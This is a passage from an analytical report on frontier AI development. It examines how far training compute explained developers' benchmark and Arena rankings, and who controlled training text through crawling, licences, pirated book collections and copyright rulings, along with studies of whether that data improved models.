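These recalculations are rough, since correcting the compute of every mixture-of-experts model would also change β, but the 80–90% figure is still probably much too high. The weaker claim, that models with far more compute usually score higher, is better supported. It doesn't depend on any particular pair of models, and the relationship appears in every version of the regression.

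However, the relationship is weaker among large models. For the larger half of the major developers' models, β falls from 0.789 to 0.467, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by only 1.6. At that rate, doubling the compute of a model that scores 70% would raise its score to about 73%. Some of the drop in β may come from errors in the closed developers' compute figures, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

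MMLU-Pro is also only one exam. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, Mertens and colleagues get broadly similar results, but recipes matter more. Shared progress had the same effect as using 11 times the compute, and models from the same developer differed 186-fold in efficiency.

### Compute outside the final training run

Mertens and colleagues leave out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they lacked data on how much compute these models use when answering. With them included, frontier progress depends less on training compute, though scale remains the largest factor.

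Reasoning models weakened the link further after 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the methods behind these models let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, such as coding. Epoch AI also notes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute.

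This doesn't mean that OpenAI needed less compute overall. Its projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. More of that money went on finding better methods, which can itself take a lot of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled every year. So a developer's efficiency comes partly from the compute it used for research, but a comparison of final training runs would count that efficiency as skill. Barnett still expects that a cap on compute alone would not slow innovation dramatically, which suggests that many useful ideas take little compute to test.

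### Efficient small models

Mertens and colleagues attribute a much larger role to training recipes below the frontier. They looked for the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6% using 10^23.1 operations, while Nvidia's later Minitron 4B scored 18.0% using only 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. Shared progress and the developers' own techniques contributed about equally to this reduction. When small developers are included, the reduction is almost 8,000-fold.

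Minitron's compute figure, however, excludes the training of the larger model it was made from. The figure covers only the training of a 4-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens. Nvidia made that model by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter one, which it had already trained on 8 trillion tokens, and then training the smaller version to imitate the original. Training the original took about 7 × 10²³ operations, more than five times as many as Flan-UL2 took. The saving is therefore available only to a company that already has the larger model.

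Microsoft's Phi models raise a similar problem. In 2022 the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, an easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. By 2024 Phi-3-mini could do it with 3.8 billion, according to Stanford HAI. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did. But Microsoft trained the Phi models partly on text that larger models had written for the purpose, and the formula ignores the compute behind those larger models. Epoch AI asks whether that compute should count towards the smaller model's total. If it should, some of Microsoft's apparent efficiency came from OpenAI's compute, which Microsoft had unusually good access to.

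The 61-fold gap between developers is Nvidia's lead over small developers, so it also depends on a company that made small models out of large ones. But Nvidia comes last among the major developers when only the larger half of their models is counted, and the coefficients then imply that every other major developer was more than 20,000 times as efficient as Nvidia. No real difference in skill could be that large, so one or two unusual models probably explain the result.

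The estimates for the leading developers are too imprecise to be useful. OpenAI's coefficient corresponds to about ten times the efficiency of small developers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from one-fifth to more than 500 times. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as uncertain, so the study can't show whether any of the three was more efficient than the others.

The 41-fold spread within companies is better evidence that recipes vary, but part of it comes from different adaptations of the same base model, some for purposes that MMLU-Pro doesn't test. Most entries in the sample come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models, and 770 of those entries share only 211 base models.

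### Compute and rank among the leaders

The table compares Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used by five leading developers, in H100-equivalents, with each developer's best Arena score a few months later. The scores come from Stanford HAI's 2025 report and Stanford HAI (2026), and are comparable only within a column.

| Developer | Compute, end of 2024 | Arena score, February 2025 | Compute, end of 2025 | Arena score, March 2026 |
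|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,385 | 1,580,000 | 1,494 |
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,366 | 1,740,000 | 1,481 |
| Meta | 248,000 | 1,269 | 996,000 | – |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,284 | 1,190,000 | 1,503 |
| xAI | 203,000 | 1,288 | 635,000 | 1,495 |

In February 2025 the two developers with the most compute also had the two highest scores, which is some evidence that compute helped. The other three ranked in reverse order of compute, so Meta scored lowest despite having more compute than Anthropic or xAI. The rank correlation between compute and score is 0.6, but with only five developers, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about one time in six. DeepSeek, which isn't in the table and had far fewer chips, scored 1,362, four points below OpenAI.

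A year later the pattern had disappeared. Of the four developers with a score in the last column, OpenAI had the most compute and the lowest score, while xAI had the least compute and the second-highest score. Only 22 points separated the four, which gives the top scorer an expected win rate of 53% against the bottom one, so their order means little. But OpenAI had nearly three times as much compute as xAI, so a strong effect of compute should have been visible.

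Anthropic used a little over half as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2024. How close it came depends on the test. In February 2025 it was 82 points behind on the Arena, so voters would have preferred OpenAI's best model about 62% of the time. In coding it was ahead. Willison recorded an early ranking from a separate Arena for building web pages, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1,213 points and GPT-4o about 973. That corresponds to a win rate of 80% for Anthropic's model. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes that OpenAI itself considered even GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

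Developers trained many of the models in the table before they had all the chips it lists. xAI's February 2025 score is for Grok-2, which it trained on rented chips before its own data centre opened. Grok-3 is a better test of what the new chips could do. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, about 15 times Grok-2's. That increase was enough to move xAI from the second group to first place on the Arena when Grok-3 came out later in February, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead in March.

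The leader could also change much faster than any developer's supply of chips. Google took first place from OpenAI in mid-November 2024, lost it on 21 November and regained it on 6 December, according to Neowin's *Google's new Gemini model now holds the No. 1 spot* (2024).

The number of chips a company owned was an even poorer guide to its rank than the number it used. Meta owned about 829,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, more than twice what OpenAI used, but needed most of them for its social networks. Epoch AI estimated, in figures published by the chart website Voronoi, that Amazon already had about 290,000 by mid-2024. That was more than Anthropic was using at the end of the year, but Amazon rented chips to customers, including Anthropic. Amazon's best model, Nova Pro, appeared only in December 2024 and did not challenge the leaders.

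### Why a twofold advantage decides so little

The spread in efficiency between models helps to explain why the leaders' order did not follow their compute. Suppose that two developers are equally good on average, and that the luck and judgement behind each model vary as widely as in Mertens and colleagues' data. If this variation follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles implies a standard deviation of 0.63. The difference between two models then has a standard deviation of 0.63 × √2 ≈ 0.89, and

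chance that the model with more compute scores higher = Φ(log₁₀(compute ratio) ÷ 0.89)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Compute advantage | Chance of the higher score |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 63% |
| 10-fold | 87% |
| 100-fold | 99% |

Developers' flagship models probably vary less than this, because companies test them more carefully and don't design them for narrow purposes. A twofold compute advantage may therefore be worth somewhat more than 63%. Still, OpenAI had only about twice as much compute as Anthropic, while a start-up with a hundredth of OpenAI's compute had almost no chance of matching OpenAI's best model without building on another developer's model.

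### How much compute was enough?

The evidence that developers needed large amounts of compute to compete is much stronger than the evidence that more compute put them ahead. Epoch AI identified 33 models, released up to mid-2025, that developers had probably trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, about half of GPT-4's total. The list includes models from all five developers that led the Arena in November 2024. However, Epoch AI inferred the compute for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely from benchmark scores, so using those figures to show that compute produces high scores would be circular. The estimates for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10²⁵) and xAI's Grok-2 (3.0 × 10²⁵) rest on independent evidence, and Meta ranked lower than xAI despite using more compute.

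Inflection, Nvidia and the oil company Saudi Aramco each trained a model with at least 10²⁵ operations (Inflection-2, Nemotron-4 340B and Metabrain, respectively), but none of these models ranked with the best.

The amount needed to match a given model also fell over time. If shared progress was worth a factor of 7.5, matching the original GPT-4 in late 2024 would have taken about

(2.1 × 10²⁵) ÷ 7.5 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations

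That is close to the total for DeepSeek-V3, which was considerably better than the original GPT-4. 01 AI's Yi-Lightning ranked near the top of the Arena in late 2024 and, according to Epoch AI, also took slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Developers short of compute could therefore match GPT-4 much sooner than they could match the newest frontier models.

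## Who controlled the text and video that models were trained on?

Besides chips, developers needed trillions of words of text. No company controlled most of it in 2023 and 2024. Developers copied it from the public internet and from pirated books, usually without asking. But ChatGPT's success made text more valuable, so the owners of that text began to block crawlers and charge for access.

### The main sources

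US developers who copied text without permission mostly relied on fair use. This rule allows some unlicensed copying, depending largely on the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original.

| Source | Who could get it | Legal footing in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Anyone with a crawler | Fair use, disputed |
| Books | Buyers, licence holders, users of pirate libraries | Licences, or fair use, disputed |
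| Computer code | Anyone, if the code was public | Open-source licences with conditions, fair use |
| News archives | Crawlers for free articles, licence holders for the rest | Licences, or fair use, disputed |
| Forum and social media posts | The platform's owner and its licence holders | Users' agreement to the platform's terms |
| Video transcripts | Google for YouTube, others only against YouTube's rules | Google's agreements with video makers |
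| Chatbot conversations | The company that runs the chatbot | Users' agreement to its terms, often with an opt-out |

The open web was the most evenly shared source. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has copied more than 250 billion web pages and lets anyone download them. Public code was almost as easy to get. Microsoft owns GitHub, the main website for sharing code, but other companies could copy its public part.

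Chatbot conversations were the least shared kind of training data. OpenAI could train on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out, but by default it could not train on what businesses sent through its API. Outsiders got only small samples. The WildChat project, for example, collected a million conversations by running a website that passed people's requests to OpenAI's models.

### YouTube and the pirate libraries

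Metz (2024) reported in *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for AI*, a New York Times investigation, that by late 2021 OpenAI had used up the reputable English text it could find online. Its researchers built a speech-recognition program, Whisper, and used it to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos for GPT-4. YouTube forbids automated downloading and the use of its videos in services independent of the site. OpenAI's employees knew they were in a legal grey area but believed that training on the videos was fair use.

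The Times was suing OpenAI when it published this, and its sources were anonymous. However, Victor's *Why YouTube Could Give Google an Edge in AI* had also reported, citing someone with direct knowledge, that OpenAI secretly trained on YouTube data.

At 150 words a minute, a million hours of transcribed speech comes to 9 billion words, or about 11 billion tokens. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4's training set, but 11 billion tokens is less than a thousandth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. If the transcripts helped much, it was probably because natural conversation is rare in written text.

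Google transcribed YouTube videos too. Metz reports that some Google employees knew what OpenAI was doing, but that Google did not intervene because a complaint could have drawn attention to its own use of creators' copyrighted videos. Google's spokesman said the company did not know about OpenAI's practices, and Google says its agreements with YouTube creators allow it to train on some of their content. Owning YouTube therefore put Google in a stronger legal position than OpenAI but did not stop OpenAI from using the videos.

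Meta faced a similar shortage in early 2023. The head of its generative AI team told executives that the team had already used almost every English-language book, essay, poem and news article on the internet. Managers discussed paying $10 a book for the rights to new titles, or buying the publisher Simon & Schuster. They decided that negotiating licences would take too long, and that Meta could follow the "market precedent" of OpenAI, which seemed to be using copyrighted material. By July 2024 Meta had found enough text for Llama 3.1.

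Many of the books came from pirate collections. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly every frontier LLM was trained on books from such collections, including the LibGen library and Books3, a file of more than 190,000 copyrighted books. Anthropic later switched to buying and scanning millions of printed books.

OpenAI does not disclose which books it used, so outsiders have to test its models. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, gave models a paragraph from a book alongside three machine-written paraphrases and asked which was the original. They then checked whether a model did better on books published before its training data ended than on later ones, which it can't have seen. A score of 50% means no difference, and 100% means the test separates the two groups perfectly. On the paywalled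 parts of 34 books from the publisher O'Reilly Media, all of which were in LibGen, GPT-4o scored 82% and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 54%.

The result suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on paywalled books. The sample is small, and one of the three researchers, Tim O'Reilly, founded the company that publishes the books. GPT-4o also scored only 64% on the free previews, although these are easier to find online. Rosenblat and colleagues suggest that the previews may be more formulaic and so harder to remember.

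No developer seems to have had exclusive training material from books. Liu and colleagues got models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek to reproduce long passages from copyrighted books, and the three models had memorised largely the same passages. They attribute this overlap mainly to shared training data.

### What the platform owners could use

Google and Meta held much more text than they could train on. In the summer of 2023, Google broadened its privacy policy to let it use publicly available information for more of its AI products. According to Metz, one reason was to use public Google Docs and restaurant reviews on Google Maps. Google said the change did not lead it to train on additional types of data, and that it used people's documents only with their explicit permission.

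Meta's social networks were less useful for training than their size suggests. Many people had deleted their older Facebook posts, few had written anything like an essay there, and Meta had restricted its own use of personal data after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018. Meta did have billions of public photos and videos, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said this collection was larger than Common Crawl.

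xAI trained on public posts on X, whose users could opt out. Posts are short, but new ones appear constantly, so they are probably more valuable for answering questions about current events than for teaching a model to write or reason.

### Websites block the crawlers

A website can list the crawlers it does not want in a file called robots.txt. The file has no legal force, but the major search engines obey it and many AI developers say they do. In the second half of 2023, OpenAI and Google gave websites a way to opt out of AI training, and many sites immediately used it.

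In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supply three widely used training datasets. They counted text as restricted if its website completely blocked at least one of the AI developers or web archives they studied. The restricted share of the text rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% in April 2024. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%. It rose most for news sites, from 3% to nearly 45%.

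Most of these sites did not block every crawler. The table covers the largest sites in C4, one of the three datasets, and shows how much of their text each crawler could not collect in April 2024.

| Crawler | Text blocked |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% |
| Google, for AI training | 9.8% |
| Cohere | 4.9% |
| Meta | 4.1% |
| Google Search | 1.0% |

Sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers most often because it was the best-known developer. Longpre and colleagues think many site owners did not know about the smaller developers' crawlers or had not updated their lists of crawlers to block. Some sites tried to block Anthropic but used crawler names that the company did not recognise.

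Blocking also did not affect text that developers had already copied, so OpenAI kept whatever it had collected before 2023. A newcomer could still download Common Crawl's older archives, so it mainly lost access to recent text, especially news. Some developers may have lost even less, since publishers accused several of them of ignoring robots.txt.

Websites' terms of service were stricter than their robots.txt files and placed some restriction on crawling 45% of the text in C4. Most crawlers ignore these terms, although a website might be able to enforce them in court.

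### Google's search crawler

Most publishers could not realistically block Google's search crawler, because they would lose their visitors from Google Search. Google offered publishers a separate opt-out from AI training, but it covered less than many of them probably assumed.

Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, testified on 2 May 2025 that publishers' opt-out from AI training covered only DeepMind's training. He was speaking at a hearing in *United States v. Google*, in which the court was deciding how to restore competition in online search. He said that Google's search division could take a Gemini model from DeepMind and train it further on the text that publishers had withheld, for use in search products such as AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results (Bloomberg's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out*). Publishers who wanted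 to appear in Google Search therefore had to accept some AI training on their text (Pixel Envy's *Publisher Opt-Outs Affected Half of Google’s A.I. Training*).

A lawyer for the US Justice Department also showed Collins an internal document from August 2024, according to which Google had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens because publishers had opted out. Since 160 billion tokens is only about 1% of what Meta used for Llama 3.1, the document probably described one dataset and not everything DeepMind trained on.

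The same document listed YouTube videos and records of people's search sessions as data that could improve Google's models. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had suggested training a model on search data to see how much it helped, but Collins was not aware that Google had done so. OpenAI and Anthropic had no comparable way to obtain text that publishers had withheld. On this evidence, though, Google used the opted-out text to improve its search products, not the Gemini models that competed with GPT-4o and Claude.

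### What licences cost

Reddit and X both ended free large-scale access to their posts in 2023. xAI didn't need to pay an outsider for X's posts, while other developers had to negotiate for access. According to the stock-market filing quoted by 9to5Mac, Reddit signed data licences in January 2024 worth $203 million over two to three years, with at least $66.4 million due in 2024. Google's share was $60 million a year, according to a Reuters report cited by 404 Media.

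OpenAI signed its own agreement with Reddit that May. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI may pay Reddit $70M for licensing deal* estimates the fee by subtracting Google's fee from 10% of Reddit's 2024 revenue. That estimate may be too high because Reddit probably had other customers. Its January contracts already guaranteed about $6 million more than Google alone was paying.

In May 2024, OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, a reported $250 million over five years. The sum included credits for using OpenAI's technology as well as cash (The Japan Times, 2024). According to the Free Speech Center, OpenAI could use new and archived articles to train models and to answer users' questions. Only part of the price was therefore for training data. OpenAI made similar agreements with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the Financial Times and others.

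| Expense | Amount |
|---|---|
| Google's Reddit licence | $60 million a year |
| OpenAI's Reddit licence | perhaps $70 million a year |
| OpenAI's News Corp licence | about $50 million a year |
| GPT-4's final training run (amortised) | $40 million, once |
| OpenAI's research and development compute, 2024 | about $5 billion |

Each of these licences cost more per year than the hardware and electricity for GPT-4's final training run. But OpenAI's two licences together cost only about 2.4% of what it spent on research and development compute in 2024. For MiniMax, the same two licences would have cost 85% of what it spent on such compute in a year.

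Economists disagree about whether this is a barrier to entry. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, argue that access to huge proprietary datasets gives large companies a lasting advantage. They also describe the opposing view of Abbott and Marar, who think open data and data markets give start-ups enough to train on. Reddit's sales to both Google and OpenAI partly support Abbott and Marar, because neither buyer got exclusive access. But a small developer could not have paid Reddit's prices, which supports Marty and Warin's argument.

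### How much public text is left?

If public text ran out, privately held text would become much more important. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated when this might happen. They began with the number of pages in Google's search index, about 250 billion, and used Common Crawl to estimate the average amount of text on a page, about 7,000 bytes. A token takes up about four bytes, so the index contains roughly

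(250 × 10⁹) × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

After allowing for uncertainty in each number, Villalobos and colleagues put the median at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then lowered the figure because only 10–40% of web text is good enough to train on, and raised it because a developer can use the same text several times before it stops helping much. Using a fifth of the text three times, for example, is equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens of new text. Their overall estimate of the effective stock is also about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

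The largest training sets contained about 10 trillion tokens in early 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate gives

10 trillion × 2.4⁴ ≈ 330 trillion tokens

The median forecast is that developers will use the whole stock in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. They would use it up sooner if they trained small models on unusually large amounts of text to make the models cheaper to run, as Meta did with Llama 3.

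The forecast has changed once since 2022, when *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues) predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The paper assumed that about half of that text had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments found that carefully filtered web pages could work even better, which made the estimated stock about five times larger. Evidence that models can learn from repeated text increased the estimate by a further factor of two to five.

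Llama 3.1's 15 trillion training tokens were only about 5% of the effective stock of public text, so the total amount was not yet a limit in 2024. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* reports that Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, have nevertheless said that developers have exhausted the available data or reached "peak data". They may have meant the best text, which had run short by 2021, as OpenAI found. The forecast also counts all usable text in Google's index, including pages that some developers' crawlers can't reach.

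Training on all private text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and similar platforms hold about 1,000 trillion tokens, and that messaging apps hold about as many. No developer could use all of it, because several competing companies hold the data and training on private messages would seriously violate people's privacy.

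### Copyright law and who gains from it

As of November 2026, US courts had not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work without permission, according to Williams (2026) in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. Three rulings have shaped the argument.

| Case | Ruling | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not | One trial judge, and the parties settled |
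| *Kadrey v. Meta*, June 2025 | Meta's training on books was fair use | The authors had offered too little evidence of lost sales |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, September 2026 | Training a legal search tool on a competitor's summaries was not fair use | The tool did not generate text |

Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains that the judge in *Bartz* treated training and piracy as separate questions. He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought. If other courts agree, a developer can legally train on a book for the price of a used copy and the cost of scanning it.

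Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026 (Mills 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). The settlement covered roughly half a million books at about $3,000 each, 300 times the price Meta's managers had discussed. Anthropic could raise that much from investors, but paying it would have bankrupted a start-up the size of Adept.

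*Ross* is the only one of the three rulings from an appeals court, and commentators disagree about how far it reaches. Mills reads it as rejecting fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, agrees that it threatens LLM developers, but he writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. The law firm Sterne Kessler pointed out before the ruling that Ross's tool served the same purpose as the original, which is harder to claim about a general chatbot. The ruling does not bind the courts in New York and California that handle most of the cases against LLM developers. According to CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026), which argues for fair use on behalf of technology companies, the next major test is the group of lawsuits against OpenAI.

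If Mills's reading prevails, each licence that a wealthy developer signs will be further evidence that a licensing market exists, which will make it harder for a poorer developer to claim fair use.

Paying for data would add to F, the yearly cost of staying at the frontier, and reduce the number of developers that could break even. Meta's managers discussed paying $10 for a book. At that price, and at about 100,000 tokens per book, 15 trillion tokens would cost $1.5 billion. Most web text would surely cost much less. Still, the sum makes it easier to see why Sy Damle, a lawyer for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that even collective licensing could not work for so much data.

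The largest developers could afford such payments, and Google, Meta and xAI would need to buy less data because their users have already agreed to some use of their posts and videos. Companies outside US jurisdiction might also benefit if they could keep training on the same books without paying.

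## Did privately held data make models better?

Developers took legal risks and signed expensive licences to get text that other people controlled. The ideal test of whether this text improved models would be to train two large models that differ only in whether their data include it. At frontier scale this would cost tens of millions of dollars, so researchers have mostly looked for traces of the text in finished models or compared much smaller ones. In most of their tests, privately held text made only a small difference, and it helped most where public text was scarce.

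### Pirated books and the missing-name test

Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 12,916 books, about half of which are in the pirated Books3 collection. They took about 100 short passages from each book, each with exactly one name, then hid the name and asked the models to fill it in.

A simple comparison of books inside and outside Books3 would be misleading because the pirates may have favoured popular books, which models would learn more about anyway from reviews and quotations. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used year of publication as an instrument, meaning something that affects whether a book is in Books3 but has no other effect on how much a model learns about it. Books3 contains far more books from the early and middle 2010s than from other years, probably because the pirate library behind it was most active then.

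Suppose (with invented numbers) that 70% of books from 2014 are in Books3 but only 30% of those from 2022, and that a model fills in 13% of the names in the 2014 books and 12% in the 2022 books. If the year matters only through Books3, a 40-point difference in membership caused a one-point difference in accuracy, so the effect of being in Books3 is

1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 percentage points

The study applies the same logic to all years at once.

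| Model | Average accuracy | Effect of Books3, in points | Effect relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | +2.8 | +23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | +2.3 | +21% |
| Llama 70B | 15% | +1.3 | +9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | +1.0 | +7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | +1.1 | +7% |
| Llama 8B | 4% | +0.1 (no clear effect) | – |

The effect was larger for books with few reviews on Goodreads. A model can learn about a famous book from summaries and quotations on the web, so the full text adds less. For books with more than 1,000 reviews the effect was negative, which Jia and Nagaraj call puzzling. The negative effect may mean that the year of publication also affects accuracy in some other way.

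The researchers also took the full text of every book in their sample from LibGen, another pirate library. Developers who trained on LibGen may therefore have had the sampled books that were not in Books3, in which case the study underestimates how much the full text helps.

The copyright scholar Sag (2025), in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects that filling in names measures memorisation, and that earlier researchers had used the test for that purpose. A model could recall many names and still be bad at summarising, translating or following instructions. Sag thinks the score reveals "almost nothing" about general performance.

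Sag is right that a 21% gain on this test doesn't make GPT-4o 21% better. Jia and Nagaraj acknowledge that their measure is narrow, although they refer to performance in their title and abstract. Even on a test this sensitive to having seen the exact words, Books3 helped GPT-4o get only two or three more names right per hundred. Recall has some value when someone asks a chatbot about a little-known book. But the study is much stronger evidence that developers trained on pirated books than that the books made their models more capable.

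### Books and benchmark scores

According to an article reposted by the blog newscontroller (2025), Meta tested how books affect Llama's capability by replacing part of the model's training data with books from LibGen and retraining it. It ran the test once with fiction and books on science and technology, and once with fiction alone. Both versions did notably better on standard benchmarks.

In court, however, Meta argued that individual books were almost worthless. Vincent quotes a report that Meta's expert witness found a single book changed benchmark performance by less than 0.06%, which was no different from noise. Both findings can be true, because one book is a tiny part of a collection of many thousands. Competition depends on the effect of the whole collection, since developers get books in bulk. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* also described books as "especially valuable training data",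 according to the Authors Guild, which represents writers.

At the Norwegian government's request, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, trained models with 7 billion parameters with and without books and newspapers that publishers control. The dataset with publishers' text had 82 billion words, about 26 billion of them from publishers, compared with 40 billion in the dataset without it. Both models trained for equally long, so the one with less text went through its text more times. On 28 Norwegian-language tasks, the model with publishers' text scored 6.7% higher on average.

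The researchers then gave the model without publishers' text some extra training on one type of text at a time.

| Text added | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | +6.4% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.2% |
| Fiction books | −1.4% |

Some of these gains may come from the extra training itself, which the comparison model did not get. Fiction made the model's writing more varied but lowered the average despite the extra training. This conflicts with Meta's result for fiction, perhaps because the two teams used different tests and languages.

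When de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, which had already been trained mainly on English text, adding publishers' text made very little difference. They suggest that the total amount of text may matter more than its source, or that the model had already been trained on similar material. Either explanation would also apply to frontier developers. Publishers' archives are therefore probably worth most for languages with little public text, and less for English.

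### Leaving out sites that block crawlers

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how much model performance a developer loses by respecting websites that block AI crawlers. This loss, which they call the data compliance gap, is the score of a model trained on all the text minus the score of an otherwise identical model trained without the blocked sites.

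Researchers started with FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and removed every site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the number of tokens by 8%. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version. Averaged over ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the original version scored 42.5%, and the model trained without those sites scored 42.8%. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well gave a score of 42.6%.

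However, models this small could barely do some of the tests. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, both scored between 20% and 21%, about what guessing would give. Scores like these can't show whether the missing text mattered.

The gap was so small partly because of copies elsewhere on the web. Before the filtering, 0.35% of documents shared a long passage with a New York Times article. Afterwards, 0.27% still did, mostly because other sites had republished the articles.

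Specialist knowledge was harder to replace. Fan and colleagues continued training a model that had been trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the blocked sites, adding back the sites from one field at a time. Medical sites raised its score on PubMedQA, a test on biomedical research, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. News sites brought no consistent gain, but they supplied only about 1 billion tokens, compared with about 10 billion from the medical sites, which may explain some of the difference.

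### Models built on open text

By mid-2024 anyone could download as much text as Meta had used for Llama 3.1. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a public collection of 15 trillion tokens, filtered from 96 Common Crawl snapshots of the web.

Filtering mattered a great deal. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports 416 experiments on text from Common Crawl. The best method ranked pages by their resemblance to examples of clear answers, some from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and kept the top 10%. A model trained on the result scored 41.0 on a set of 22 tests, scaled so that guessing earns zero. The same model scored 34.2 when trained on C4, an older and less strictly filtered dataset also from Common Crawl.

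Li and colleagues also tested whether curated sources still helped. They replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from Stack Exchange. This raised a small model's score from 23.7 to 25.9 when the web text was C4, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 when the web text was their own filtered set. Good filtering could therefore provide much of the benefit that curated sources had provided, at least on tests of language understanding. They had to add specialised public datasets for code and mathematics, and their final model remained relatively weak at both.

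That model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored 63.7% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute to train, scored 66.2%.

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) set a stricter limit, using only text in the public domain or under an open licence. Their 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, performed about as well as first- and second-generation Llama models of the same size and with the same amount of training. They did well on academic knowledge and code but worse on everyday common sense, probably because few personal blogs and hobby sites have open licences. There was also too little permitted text, so Kandpal and colleagues had to use some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens.

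Both teams worked with small models. The test closest to frontier scale is a Swiss project that trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. According to *Apertus* (2025), the developers removed text from sites that had opted out by January 2025, even where an older crawl had legally collected it. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) compare the improved version with other base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions.

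| Base model | Training data public? | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Yes | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | No | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | No | 58.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Yes | 43.8% |
| OLMo 3 32B | Yes | 48.0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B-A3B | Not fully | 67.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | No | 78.0% |

The small Apertus model slightly outperforms Meta's 2024 model of the same size, but both Apertus models are far behind Alibaba's recent ones. Privately held text is probably not the main reason for this gap. Nvidia owns no social network or search engine, yet its Nemotron model scores 23 points higher than the larger Apertus. OLMo 3 uses public data, as Apertus does, but performs better with less than half the parameters. Differences in filtering, synthetic text and training methods seem more likely to explain most of the gap.

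### Conversations with users

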